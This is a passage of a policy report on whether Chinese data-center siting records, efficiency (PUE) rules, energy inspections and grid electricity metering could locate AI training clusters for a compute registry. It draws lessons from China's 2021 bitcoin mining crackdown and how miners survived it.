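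Neither measure shows how much capacity is in the zones rather than elsewhere in the hub regions. The eight hubs cover all or part of 14 of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions. Jiangsu, one of four regions in the Yangtze River Delta hub, had 284 data centers operating at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Knowing that a cluster is in an eastern hub region therefore does not narrow the search much.

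Older eastern centers also remain large. Data centers in Shenzhen, which is in a hub region but far from the hub's Shaoguan zone, used 273 million kilowatt-hours in the first 27 days of May 2026, according to 陈. That is an average load of about 420 MW, 20% higher than a year earlier.

### What a concentrated site looks like

Data centers are much easier to find when siting policy works, as it has in Zhongwei, a city on the edge of the Tengger Desert in Ningxia. Xinhua reports that the city's zone has 10 large data center parks. Six of China's ten biggest data center operators have a presence in the city, and Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance all base data operations there. For eight to ten months a year, the outside air can cool the servers without much extra equipment.

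The zone also has its own power projects. A 500-megawatt solar farm began supplying one of China Mobile's facilities directly in May 2026, and a subsidiary of the state power company Datang was building a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm about 40 kilometers to the south. The company expects the two to generate as much electricity in a year as Zhongwei's existing and planned data centers need, which it estimates at about 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours.

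This is an average load of about 260 MW, well below Shenzhen's. The city's data administration says Zhongwei has 283,100 PFLOPS of computing capacity. If that figure measures 16-bit performance, it equals about 286,000 H100s, which would need some 480 MW at full server ratings and a PUE of 1.2. That is hard to reconcile with an average load of 260 MW.

Several explanations are possible. The city may be counting 8-bit operations, which would halve the number of H100s. Many of the accelerators may be newer and more efficient, or may sit idle much of the time. The electricity estimate might also leave out some of the parks. A regulator with both numbers could at least ask which explanation is right, and would need to ask only ten parks.

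Local officials also have some information about data center users. An official at the data administration told Xinhua that Zhongwei's facilities support the training and running of 13 large AI models and serve more than 4,900 companies. The energy-review files contain no such information. It is unclear how the administration gets these numbers, and they do not show which company trained which model on which cluster.

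A zone this large also leaves records outside the energy system. In January 2026 the environmental office in Zhongwei's Shapotou district approved a waterworks for a new part of the zone at Xuanhe. The plant will cost 136 million yuan (about $19 million) and treat 30,000 cubic meters of water a day for the companies there. The approval lists the town, the site area and the lengths of the pipes and power line. An outside researcher could use it to find an area where data centers were likely to be built.

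Even Ningxia does not direct all its data centers to the zone. In December 2024, the region adopted a plan to build up both Zhongwei and the regional capital, Yinchuan, according to *银川市算力产业发展规划* (2025), Yinchuan's own plan for the computing industry.

### Building outside the zones

Data centers bring investment, so local governments everywhere compete for them. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes nationwide competition in which towns and counties have won projects over some major cities. Officials in Dongguan, in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on an island in the coastal town of Shatian, to be finished by 2030. The site is in the Greater Bay Area hub but outside its designated zone in Shaoguan, so the park would add to the hub's share of national capacity without helping to concentrate computing in that zone.

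Some of this competition is consistent with the siting policy. Chen's other example, Jiashan, is a county next to Shanghai and inside the Yangtze River Delta's demonstration zone. It has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data center for AI training and drug development. The first phase has 15,000 PFLOPS, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, and the finished center would have twice that.

Provinces outside the eight hubs have their own programs. The city of Jiujiang, a provincial computing hub in Jiangxi, subsidizes computing and electricity (张 and 徐, 2026). It has also set up a 2 billion yuan industrial fund and has already invested more than half of it, mainly in power and computing infrastructure. In Hubei, also outside the hubs, China Mobile alone has 27 city-level data centers. The 2021 plan allows such regions to build for local needs at a "moderate" scale but does not define the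 term.

The hardest cases for a registry are projects that one region sponsors in another. Chongqing is in a hub and Xinjiang is not, but Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for energy and computing, supports a cluster of 10,000 cards or more in Xinjiang. CCTV reports that data from Chongqing already travels 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang to train large models on wind and solar power. The 2024 action plan encourages similar "computing enclaves" between eastern and western regions. By 2027, Chongqing wants to be able to schedule 100,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity. If it includes the machines in Xinjiang in that total, both governments could count them. A registry would have to record the physical address separately from the region that claims the capacity.

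Local enthusiasm has also led to underused capacity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use of AI computing centers varied widely, and that those led by local governments and state-owned investment companies especially needed to provide more value.

These underused centers are often poorly suited to the biggest jobs. The institute considers clusters of 10,000 cards necessary for training foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt for many uses. Centers with hundreds of PFLOPS, the equivalent of a few hundred H100s, are enough for smaller models and for inference. This would explain how some centers could be idle during a shortage. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the *China Securities Journal* in a June 2026 interview that the company never had quite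 enough computing power. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not buy enough GPUs.

Empty halls still matter for a registry because their buildings and power connections are already in place, so an owner who obtained accelerators could fill them much faster than build a new site. The national computing network may also make scattered sites more useful. In the same newspaper, Fang Lei of the computing provider DataCanvas said a company building a foundation model could rent capacity from different suppliers in two places and combine it over high-speed dedicated lines. If that becomes common for training, the largest runs may no longer need the largest sites.

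### What the siting records contain

The siting process also leaves records, some of them detailed. Shanghai's 上海市经济信息化委 (2023) published a list of planned data centers that met the city's construction guidelines, with each project's district, company, address, number of standard racks and total rack design power. One entry is a China Unicom data center in the Lingang area, with 3,000 racks and 18 MW. Another is a project by the operator GDS at a street address in Minhang district.

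The list also shows why officials should be careful when combining records from different places. China Unicom's project works out at 6 kilowatts per "standard" rack, while the national unit is 2.5 kilowatts. Converting Shanghai's rack count for the project at the national rate would give 7.5 MW instead of the true 18 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 18 MW would be enough for nearly 13,000 H100s, but the list does not give the type of server.

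Even counting sites is difficult. CCTV reported 26 computing centers in the Horinger New Area in late 2026, whereas Uptime Institute had counted about 42 data centers, built or planned, in the wider zone a year earlier. Part of the gap may exist because the official zone also includes a park in Ulanqab, a different city. The rest could come from planned projects, or from campuses counted as one data center in one list and several in the other.

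Gansu's 2022 measures come closer to a working registry. They call for a province-wide ledger of data centers and a list of their computing power. New sites must install monitoring equipment and connect to a provincial platform, and existing ones must do the same in batches. The platform tracks racks in use, power per rack, and electricity and water consumption. Developers must also promise not to split projects or register fictitious ones. But the measures do not cover the number or type of accelerators, or the names of the companies renting them.

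National coverage is best where siting policy has worked. The NDA's monitoring platform covers all ten zones but only some of the computing outside the hubs, according to the article republished by the Hunan Provincial Government. A regulator could therefore start with the zones, and it could send inspectors to every park in a place like Zhongwei. If it searched only the hubs and the three joint-planning zones, it could miss up to 15% of national AI capacity, equivalent to as many as 370,000 H100s, or enough for 37 clusters of 10,000. In the places it searched, it could get addresses, racks and megawatts from siting records, but it would need a chip inventory from the operators or their tenants.

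## Power-usage limits and energy inspections

A developer's approval file states how efficiently a data center is supposed to run. Once the site is operating, officials check it using energy inspections and limits on power usage effectiveness (PUE). To calculate PUE, an operator must meter the computing equipment separately. That reading is more useful for a registry than the site's total electricity use, although the PUE value itself does not show how many accelerators the site has.

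### Current limits

The main national targets come from the 2024 action plan for greener data centers, and all were set for the end of 2025. They include limits on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The plan limits PUE to 1.25 for new large sites and 1.2 for hubs, although Uptime Institute lists looser limits of 1.3 and 1.25. For 2030, the plan sets no number, only a goal that average PUE reach an internationally advanced level.

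| Data centers covered | PUE limit | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| All, as a national average | 1.5 | Target |
| New or expanded large and ultra-large sites | 1.25 | Action plan, applied through the energy-conservation review |
| Projects in the hubs | 1.2 | Action plan, applied through the energy-conservation review |
| New, rebuilt or expanded sites anywhere | 1.5 | Mandatory national standard |
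| Existing Beijing sites using at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year | 1.35 | Local limit, with a surcharge above it |

The national target was easy to meet. The average power usage effectiveness (PUE) was already 1.46 at the end of 2024, according to the think tank 中国发展研究基金会 (China Development Research Foundation). The hub limit is much tighter. Even the 306 computing facilities with a national "green" label averaged 1.25 in early 2026. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, only 35% of Chinese data centers less than ten years old had a PUE below 1.3, though few Chinese operators answered.

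The mandatory standard is GB 40879, *Maximum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2021), which took effect in November 2022. The draft sent for approval sets three grades, with ceilings of 1.20, 1.30 and 1.50, and makes the worst grade the legal limit. The standards vendor ChineseStandard.net still listed the standard as valid in October 2025, and there is no sign of a revision since.

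A new hub site that runs at a PUE of 1.4 therefore meets the mandatory standard but exceeds the limit for its energy-conservation review. Enforcing the stricter limits depends on officials comparing the running site with its approval.

The standard also has gaps. It excludes edge data centers, which are small sites near users with up to 100 standard racks (250 kilowatts of equipment, or about 180 H100s). It is written for air-cooled buildings, and it is unclear how far it covers halls with liquid-cooled chips. Uptime Institute reports that some data centers at Horinger use full or partial liquid cooling, depending on how much power each rack needs, so this gap could affect the densest AI clusters.

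### How operators measure PUE

A developer first calculates a design value from the electricity the site and its computing equipment are expected to use in a year. Once the site is running, testers record the power drawn by the whole site and by its computing equipment at several outdoor temperatures, for at least 12 hours each time, and weight the results by how often each temperature range occurs in that city. A site that meters its electricity all year also needs a second measured value from the full year's readings. A site qualifies for a grade only if its design value and every measured value fall within the ceiling, and each measured value is less than 1.05 times the design value. For example, a hub site designed for 1.2 would have to measure below 1.26.

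The approval draft includes a real example from Shanghai, where the computing equipment ran at about 75% load. On a July day at 35°C, the site drew 7,392 kilowatts, of which 5,177 went to computing, for a PUE of 1.43. On a December day at −1°C, it drew 6,252 kilowatts, of which 5,065 went to computing, for a PUE of 1.23. Weighting the readings from all five test days by Shanghai's climate gives a PUE of 1.35 for the year. With the draft's weights for Zhangjiakou, the hub zone northwest of Beijing, the same readings give 1.29, and the difference comes entirely from the climate.

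Partial load can have a larger effect, because some overhead stays constant when the servers use less power. Suppose a hall is designed for 10 MW of computing and 2.5 MW of overhead, of which 1 MW is constant. At full load its PUE is 1.25. At 30% load, computing falls to 3 MW but overhead falls only to 1.45 MW, so the PUE rises to 1.48. A new data center that fills slowly could miss its target for years, even if the developer built what it promised.

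Under the standard, total electricity is measured before the site's transformers. In the approval draft, the meter for computing equipment normally goes after the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed equipment that feeds the servers. If the power distribution cabinets have their own transformers, the meter goes after those instead. If fans in the racks help with cooling, the meter goes on the circuit that feeds the computing equipment.

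A site looks more efficient than it is if its computing load is metered before the power supply instead of at the servers. For example, a site that draws 13 MW and delivers 10 MW to its servers has a PUE of 1.30. If the power supply loses about 0.5 MW, metering before it raises the measured computing load to 10.5 MW and lowers the calculated PUE to 1.24. Anyone using that reading to estimate the number of accelerators would also overestimate it by about 360 H100s.

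### What the computing meter adds

Because PUE is a ratio, sites with the same value can hold very different numbers of accelerators. Suppose two data centers have a PUE of 1.25. One draws 5 MW and the other 50 MW, so their computing equipment uses 4 MW and 40 MW. If both are full of H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and networking, the first has about 2,860 and the second about 28,600. But if ordinary web servers use nine-tenths of the computing power at the second site, it also has only about 2,860 H100s, even though its PUE is still 1.25.

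The separate computing figure removes the error that comes from assuming a PUE. If the Shanghai site contained only H100 servers, an official who had only its total power and assumed a PUE of 1.2 would estimate 4,400 H100s in July and 3,700 in December. With the computing figure, the official would estimate about 3,700 and 3,600. The standard counts servers, storage and network switches as computing equipment, which is roughly what the 1.4-kilowatt figure includes. The computing figure would still not show the type of chip or the share of ordinary servers.

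Test results can also indicate how much equipment a site could hold. Under an annex to the approval draft, anyone who publishes a PUE test result should disclose the city, the test period, total power, and the computing equipment's power and percentage load. If that percentage is a share of design capacity, the Shanghai site could support about 6.9 MW of computing equipment, or roughly 4,900 H100s. The annex is not binding, but officials could ask operators for the same figures.

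The draft requires separate measurements for each building on a campus. For phased projects, it uses the smallest finished unit that testers can assess. This would help a registry because a training cluster may occupy one building on a campus mostly used for other work.

PUE limits also make it harder to understate computing power. Under a compute cap, an operator might want to report some of its computing electricity as cooling. Because the grid company meters the total, this would raise the reported PUE. A hub site that drew 100 MW at a true PUE of 1.15 could reclassify only about 3.6 MW, enough for about 2,600 H100s, before it reached the limit of 1.2. Today operators have the opposite incentive, since overstating computing electricity makes them look more efficient. Neither limit would stop a company from describing accelerators as ordinary servers.

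### Inspections in Shanghai and Beijing

Under MIIT's 2026 inspection program, local officials should "in principle" inspect all companies in the listed industries, including computing facilities, during 2026 and 2027, according to 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper. They must also publish the names of violators and check whether companies caught in 2025 have fixed their problems. MIIT encourages officials to bring in outside specialists and have inspection results filed online. But officials must follow State Council rules that limit the burden of inspections on businesses, which may discourage site visits.

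Shanghai's industry commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), has published two lists of data centers for the program. The first covers 17 computing facilities to be inspected as part of a key industry. The second covers 94 more, each with over 800 standard racks, which must show that they comply with mandatory energy limits. At the national rate of 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 800 racks hold 2 megawatts of equipment, or about 1,400 H100s. If Shanghai's racks are typically closer to the 6 kilowatts of those at China Unicom's Lingang project, the threshold would be nearer 3,400 H100s.

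Both groups start by inspecting themselves. The 17 facilities had to compare their performance with the standards and send two stamped paper copies of their report to the city's energy conservation center by September 11. The larger group had to fill in an online form on 2025 energy use and send a report with supporting documents by the same date. The commission then reviews the reports and chooses sites for targeted visits. In the first stage, it is therefore mostly checking what companies have written, although the notice forbids them to conceal or invent data.

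The 2025 lists from 上海市经济信息化委 (2025) had 10 data centers for closer inspection and 77 for self-reporting. None of the 10 is among the 17 for 2026, so officials seem to be rotating the closer inspections, which would cover 27 of roughly 110 facilities in two years. To inspect every site by the end of 2027, Shanghai would have to inspect the remaining 80 or so in 2027, unless it counts self-reports as inspections.

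The second list grew by 17 entries, but not all of these are new sites. China Telecom's information park had one entry in 2025 and has five in 2026, one for each of five buildings. SenseTime's AI computing center went from one entry to two. The more detailed entries are useful for a registry, but anyone who compared the totals would overestimate construction.

Some names on the lists also suggest which buildings to examine for accelerators. These include the SenseTime buildings, Tencent's Yangtze River Delta AI computing center and a project that the operator GDS calls its "artificial intelligence project". An outside researcher can get the company and facility names, and often the building number, without access to any government database. The lists omit electricity use, PUE and chip counts.

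The Shanghai commission holds more information than it publishes. In 2025 it also told large energy users under its supervision to confirm online files on their energy consumption, renewable power purchases and main energy-using equipment. If data centers listed their servers in enough detail, these files could help distinguish AI halls from ordinary ones.

Officials in Beijing randomly select projects and check whether they comply with their energy-conservation reviews. The Beijing Development and Reform Commission checked 32 projects in the fourth quarter of 2025. At least 11 are named as data or computing centers, and three more are cloud or AI projects that may include one. Officials checked all 32 online and found one violation, at a vaccine research center. They checked ten of the projects, including five of the data centers, on December 2.

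Because online checks mostly review paperwork, these clean results are weak evidence that the data centers run as approved. The published table also gives no PUE readings.

The 2024 action plan calls for stronger checks on data centers. Energy and industry officials must inspect whether they follow their approvals, and punish illegal construction and faked energy savings. Provincial energy officials must survey data centers' total energy use and the efficiency of their main equipment. Market regulators must review energy metering at data centers that count as key energy users. The metering reviews may matter most for a registry, because the computing figure comes from operators' own meters.

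### Higher electricity prices for inefficient sites

Beijing's plan for existing data centers, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案* (2024), adds a surcharge from 2026 for sites that exceed a PUE of 1.35 in the previous year. It covers sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 0.57 MW, or about 300 H100s at that PUE. The surcharge applies only to part of the electricity:

surcharged electricity = total electricity × (actual PUE − 1.35) ÷ actual PUE

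The surcharge is 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour up to a PUE of 1.7, and 0.5 yuan above that. A site that averages 10 MW at a PUE of 1.5 would pay it on a tenth of its electricity, or 1.75 million yuan a year (about $250,000). That averages only 0.02 yuan per kilowatt-hour across all its electricity. At a PUE of 1.8, the same site would pay about 11 million yuan a year, or 0.125 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The surcharge therefore pressures the least efficient sites to improve, but an operator slightly over the limit may find it cheaper to pay than to comply.

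To send these bills, officials need each site's total electricity use and its PUE. Dividing total use by PUE gives the electricity used for computing. The plan tells districts to keep an updated ledger of existing data centers and asks the city to build a shared PUE ledger. Some sites would be connected to an energy-monitoring platform, and outside testers would take measurements on site. Beijing also promises to publish the names of data centers with a PUE of 1.35 or lower. If officials carry this out, the city would have a yearly estimate of the electricity used for computing, even at sites too small for the current energy-conservation review.

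The same plan encourages large existing data centers to convert to AI computing. Districts recommend candidates for city support, so district files should list some buildings where accelerators are replacing ordinary servers. The files would not include companies that convert without asking for support.

*APPD Market Report Article* (2025), from the property consultancy JLL, lists Shanghai, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Anhui as also having local policies that use electricity prices as Beijing does. JLL describes tiered prices for data centers as national policy, but the 2024 action plan only tells officials to study them.

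In June 2026 the NDRC and other agencies allowed regions to merge their penalty prices into one policy that caps the surcharge at 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to GMT8 Press' *Regions can merge and integrate existing differential electricity prices* (2026). It is unclear whether this covers data centers. If it does, Beijing might have to cut both of its rates, which would make the financial penalty for a high PUE even smaller.

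### The efficiency guidance on Nvidia's H20

PUE does not measure how efficiently the servers work. The 2024 action plan addresses this by requiring servers in new and expanded data centers to meet an energy-saving grade under another standard, GB 43630. But a 2023 draft of that standard covers general-purpose servers with one or two central processors, and excludes high-performance computing systems and some servers with accelerators. Uptime Institute also lists high-performance systems among the exclusions from the final version. A typical AI training server may therefore fall outside the rule, which would give developers less reason to describe such servers in their review files.

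The NDRC appears to have gone further in guidance that became public in March 2025. It was advising companies to build new data centers with chips that met new efficiency requirements, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Investing.com's *Nvidia China sales threatened by new environmental rules* (2025). Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that the US government then allowed it to sell in China, did not meet them. Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* adds that the guidance covered expansions of existing sites and would block H20 purchases "if strictly enforced".

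There is little public evidence that officials strictly enforced the requirements. Quartz reported that Nvidia had adjusted the chip to meet them and was seeking a meeting with the NDRC's chair, Zheng Shanjie. In a public response quoted in ESG Post's *Nvidia shares drop 5% amid Chinese environmental regulatory concerns*, the company defended its products' efficiency and called for changes to US export controls.

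Later Chinese pressure on Nvidia seems to have had other grounds. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in August 2025 authorities were discouraging companies from using H20s, most strongly for government and national security work. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) reported that the next month the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. US restrictions had also interrupted H20 sales in the meantime, so any effect of the energy guidance is hard to isolate.

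The NDRC could still make such guidance a condition of energy approval. Developers would then have to name their chips before construction, which the general review rules do not require. But an efficiency rule would also steer them toward chips that do more computing per kilowatt-hour.

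## Grid connections, electricity meters and the search for bitcoin miners

A data center that buys power from the public grid has an account with a grid company, and its meter records how much electricity it uses regardless of what the owner has told energy officials. Meter readings are therefore harder to fake than the forms developers fill in, and they arrive much sooner. Chinese officials already tried to find computers this way after the country banned bitcoin mining in 2021. Mining machines, like AI accelerators, fill whole halls and use a lot of electricity. Officials found many of them, but a large share of the mining seems to have survived.

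### How a data center gets its power

A developer applies for a power connection from the local grid company, which in most of China is a branch of State Grid or China Southern Power Grid. The application lists the site's address, the purpose of the power, the equipment and the expected load. The company then decides which substation will supply the site and at what voltage. An ordinary 10-kilovolt line can usually supply a few megawatts. A 10,000-card cluster needs about 17 megawatts, which generally requires several dedicated lines or a 110-kilovolt connection. A large campus may need its own substation.

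The grid company assigns the account to an industry category and installs a meter, normally where its own equipment ends and the customer's begins. National rules on energy metering (*能源计量监督管理办法*) require customers to keep a ledger of their meters and forbid them to falsify readings. Large customers typically pay one charge for capacity and another for the electricity they use, so billing records show both the size of the connection and how much of it the site is using, and the difference is the room left for more accelerators.

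The grid company knows about a large new site years before it opens. Guangdong Power Grid began planning with local officials in 2022 for Shaoguan, the designated data center zone for the Greater Bay Area hub, according to *广东算力半年用电猛增21%，全国算力耗电年均新增将超千亿度* (林, 2026). By June 2026 it had spent 740 million yuan (about $105 million) and opened three substations with a combined capacity of 840 megavolt-amperes. That is roughly 800 MW, enough in theory for about 475,000 H100s, though grid companies keep some capacity in reserve.

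A local grid official told 林 that every 10,000 standard racks add about 25 MW of load. That works out to 2.5 kW per rack, the national accounting figure, so the official's estimate either leaves out cooling or assumes that the racks run below their rating.

There is less warning when accelerators go into an existing building. A company that installs them in a hall with spare capacity has no reason to apply for another grid connection, so only the meter would show the change. The grid company may also have readings only from the main meter. Where a landlord buys the power and bills the tenants, one account can cover dozens of companies.

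### Online monitoring of major energy users

A separate system collects readings directly from large energy users. The NDRC's *重点用能单位节能管理办法* (2018) covers companies that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and those that use 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes if officials designate them. These companies must report their energy use every year and install online monitoring.

Under Shaanxi's data collection guide (2020), a monitored company's system reads its meters every 15 minutes, or every 30 or 60 minutes if that is too difficult. Once a day it sends the readings to a provincial platform, which passes them to a national one. The company also files its registration number, industry, parent group, address, latitude and longitude.

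The system is unusually useful for a registry because its readings are supposed to reach a single national platform, while energy-review files are scattered among local offices. If provinces apply the system to data centers as thoroughly as to factories, an official in Beijing could search it for every data center company that draws more than 17 MW on average.

The 15-minute readings could also help officials work out what a site does. Large training runs continue day and night, while ordinary web services are busiest when their users are awake. But AI inference is also busiest then, and storage servers may run as steadily as a training cluster. Officials could use the daily pattern to decide which sites to inspect first, though it would not prove that a site was training a model.

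Provinces and cities have added their own thresholds. At the direct conversion and a PUE of 1.2, they correspond to these loads:

| Program | Yearly energy use | Average power | Equivalent in H100s | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rules for major energy users | 10,000 tce, or 5,000 if designated | 9.3 MW, or 4.6 MW | 5,500, or 2,800 | Yearly reports and online monitoring |
| Shaanxi's online monitoring | 3,000 tce | 2.8 MW | 1,700 | 15-minute readings, sent daily |
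| Shanghai's reporting program | 5,000 tce | 4.6 MW | 2,800 | Monthly reports from industrial and IT companies |
| Shanghai's subsidized energy-management centers | 2,000 tce | 1.9 MW | 1,100 | Live readings |

The threshold for Shanghai's reporting program may be lower in practice. According to a notice from the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission and other city agencies (2026), 930 companies used at least 5,000 tce in 2025. For its yearly assessments, the city converts electricity at 2.8078 tce per 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which includes the fuel burned in power stations. If it uses the same rate to decide who must report, the threshold is about 2 MW, or 1,200 H100s.

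The national rules count energy by company, not by site. A company with five data centers of 3 MW each would use about 16,000 tce and come under the rules, although none of its sites would qualify alone. Its national record might give a single pair of coordinates for all five. A developer that set up a separate company for each site could keep every company below the threshold. Shanghai partly closes this gap by also covering sites in the city that use more than 5,000 tce but belong to companies registered elsewhere.

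The daily uploads are also coarse. Under Shaanxi's guide, each company reports the total energy that enters and leaves it, which doesn't separate servers from cooling or one hall from another. The guide's sample forms cover steel mills, power plants, refineries and other heavy industry, but not data centers.

Shanghai collects more detail from data centers that take a city subsidy for an energy-management center. The program's acceptance rules require them to connect the center to a dedicated monitoring platform for data centers. They must also link all of their main meters, at least 95% of the meters one level down and at least 80% of those below that. With so many sub-meters linked, an official might be able to tell when a single hall is filling up with new machines.

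The penalties for staying off the national system are small. A company that ignores an order to install monitoring faces a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $4,300). Hunan has a stronger sanction for new projects. Under its acceptance rules (2026), a project can't open until it passes an acceptance check, and it fails if the developer hasn't built the required monitoring system.

Under a 2026 notice, major energy users in Jiangsu must file a ledger of their energy-using equipment and an annual energy report. County officials review every report, and city officials recheck at least 10% of them, covering at least 30 companies. If data centers list their servers properly, officials could compare the equipment in the ledger with the electricity on the meter.

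### What the electricity figures show

林 reports that China's computing centers used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. This was 18.1% more than in 2024 and amounts to an average load of about 19 GW. The National Energy Administration expects the total to reach 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 6% of national consumption, according to *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上* (孙 and 杨, 2026).

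Provincial figures are more useful for finding clusters because they start from a list of facilities. Guangdong Power Grid reported that the province's 309 data centers used 5.97 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 21% from a year earlier. An earlier report by 陈, covering January to April, put the number of data centers at 307. To publish these numbers, the company must have marked which accounts were data centers and updated the list as new sites opened.

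The grid company can also produce local figures quickly. The Shenzhen figures from 陈 ran to May 27 and came out by the end of the month. In the city's Guangming district, data centers used 85% more electricity than a year earlier. In Shaoguan, data centers used five times as much electricity in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. Growth rates like these can reflect a low starting point, but even an outside researcher can use them to see where new machines are being switched on.

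Guangdong's 309 data centers average about 4.5 MW each, or about 4,750 tons of coal equivalent (tce) a year. A typical one would fall well below the 10,000 tce threshold for national monitoring unless its owner had other sites. The grid company's list includes these smaller sites, so it is a better starting point for a registry than the list of major energy users.

National statistics are less reliable. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology estimated that data centers used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, but the official growth rate for 2025 implies only about 144 billion in 2024. Data centers are very unlikely to have used less electricity in 2024 than in 2023, so the two estimates must use different methods or lists of facilities.

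Companies in the narrower official category "internet data services" used 49.4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 44%, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). The China Electricity Council, an industry association, put the year's total at more than 60 billion by mid-September.

The growth rate implies about 34 billion kilowatt-hours for the first half of 2025, so the category probably used around 70 billion that year, about two-fifths of the 170 billion for all computing centers. Telecom operators' data centers may be counted under telecommunications instead, and a bank's or carmaker's own servers under banking or manufacturing. An official who pulled every account labeled "internet data services" could therefore miss more than half of the electricity that data centers use.

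Most of this is probably ordinary bookkeeping, but a company could also misclassify a site deliberately. If it registered a 17 MW cluster as a factory, the meter would still record all of the cluster's electricity, but a search for data centers would miss it. A search for unusual factories might still find the cluster, unless it shared an account with a much larger user, such as an aluminum smelter.

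### The search for bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Electricity is their main running cost, so many settled in Inner Mongolia, where coal and wind power are cheap.

Bitcoin miners also had good reason to call themselves data centers. In 2019 Inner Mongolia was already hunting for miners that posed as "big data" companies to get cheaper electricity and land and lower taxes, Xu (2019) reported in *China's Inner Mongolia to Hunt Down Crypto Miners*. In August 2020 the region's industry department told Inner Mongolia Power Group to stop giving discounted power to 21 mining farms, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region* (2020). These included farms owned by the mining companies Bitmain and Ebang, and one owned by the state-owned operator China Telecom.

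So officials could already name 21 farms and tell the grid company which accounts to change. A miner claiming a discount could hardly hide its address, but it concealed the work its machines were doing. Officials can't distinguish a bitcoin machine from a web server by reading an electricity meter.

In spring 2021 Inner Mongolia became the first region to ban mining completely, partly to meet its energy consumption targets, according to Asia Financial. In May it set up a hotline and an email address for tips from the public. The Block's *Inner Mongolia wants general public to snitch on crypto mining operations* reports that officials also wanted tips about miners who received tax, land and power benefits while posing as data centers. Forkast.News adds landlords who housed miners and anyone who obtained electricity illegally to the list of targets. A sales manager at BitDeer, a mining company,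 said the company had already moved its machines out.

The national crackdown began in May 2021, when a State Council committee called for action against bitcoin mining. Officials in Xinjiang, Qinghai, Sichuan and Yunnan ordered closures in June. In September the NDRC and ten other agencies formalized the policy in a notice. They instructed officials to analyze unusual electricity use, inspect data centers that used a lot of power, and check big-data parks for hidden miners. They also added at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to miners' electricity prices.

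Zhejiang and Jiangsu found hundreds of crypto miners using electricity at public institutions, including state-owned companies, government agencies, universities and research institutes, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). A few mining machines barely change a university campus's electricity bill, so power records would have been a poor way to find them.

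Network traffic was a better way to find miners. Jiangsu's communications regulator identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining and estimated that they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages about 11 megawatts in total, or 2.4 kilowatts per address, which is less than one modern mining machine draws. A November 2021 guide from Renmin University of China likewise told staff to look for processors running above 90% of capacity and large numbers of outgoing network connections. It didn't suggest checking electricity use.

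Officials also relied on operators to police their customers. In June 2022 Shanghai's industry and planning commissions told the city's data center companies to check their sites for mining, including mining by customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Companies that broke the pledge risked higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. A regulator looking for training clusters could ask each data center to sign a similar declaration, which would at least make someone responsible for a false answer.

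### How much mining survived

The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which maps mining from the internet addresses of miners' computers. It put China's share of the world's bitcoin computing power at about 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, just before the national crackdown. The estimated share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022.

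Miners can't rebuild a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. Cambridge thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had disguised their locations by routing traffic through other countries. Its data came only from mining pools that agreed to share it, so the Chinese share could be too high or too low. But the pattern is strong evidence that the reported Chinese share of zero was wrong.

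The bitcoin network was drawing about 10 GW at the time. A fifth of that is 2 GW, which could run about 1.2 million H100s. If the estimate is even roughly right, a nationwide search backed by the grid companies left a very large computing load running.

The grid companies could not see some of this load. CNBC reported in December 2021 that miners had spread their machines over several sites and bought power directly from small hydropower dams. Local officials may also have tolerated miners who bought electricity that would otherwise have gone to waste.

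Tolerance seems a likely explanation for the later recovery. The mining data site Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14% in October 2025, and the analytics company CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%. Reuters linked the return to cheap power and surplus data center space, including in Xinjiang, which produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere. Local grid companies would find it hard to overlook mining on this scale. This suggests that local enforcement was the weakest part of the ban, and a cap on AI training would depend on many of the same local governments.

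### Why a training cluster is harder to hide

Most of the tricks that helped miners survive the ban would work badly for large AI training runs. Mining machines work independently and need only a modest internet connection. An owner can spread them over 50 sheds, switch them off when power is expensive and truck them to another province. Before the ban, many miners moved to Sichuan every summer for its cheap hydropower and left when the rainy season ended.

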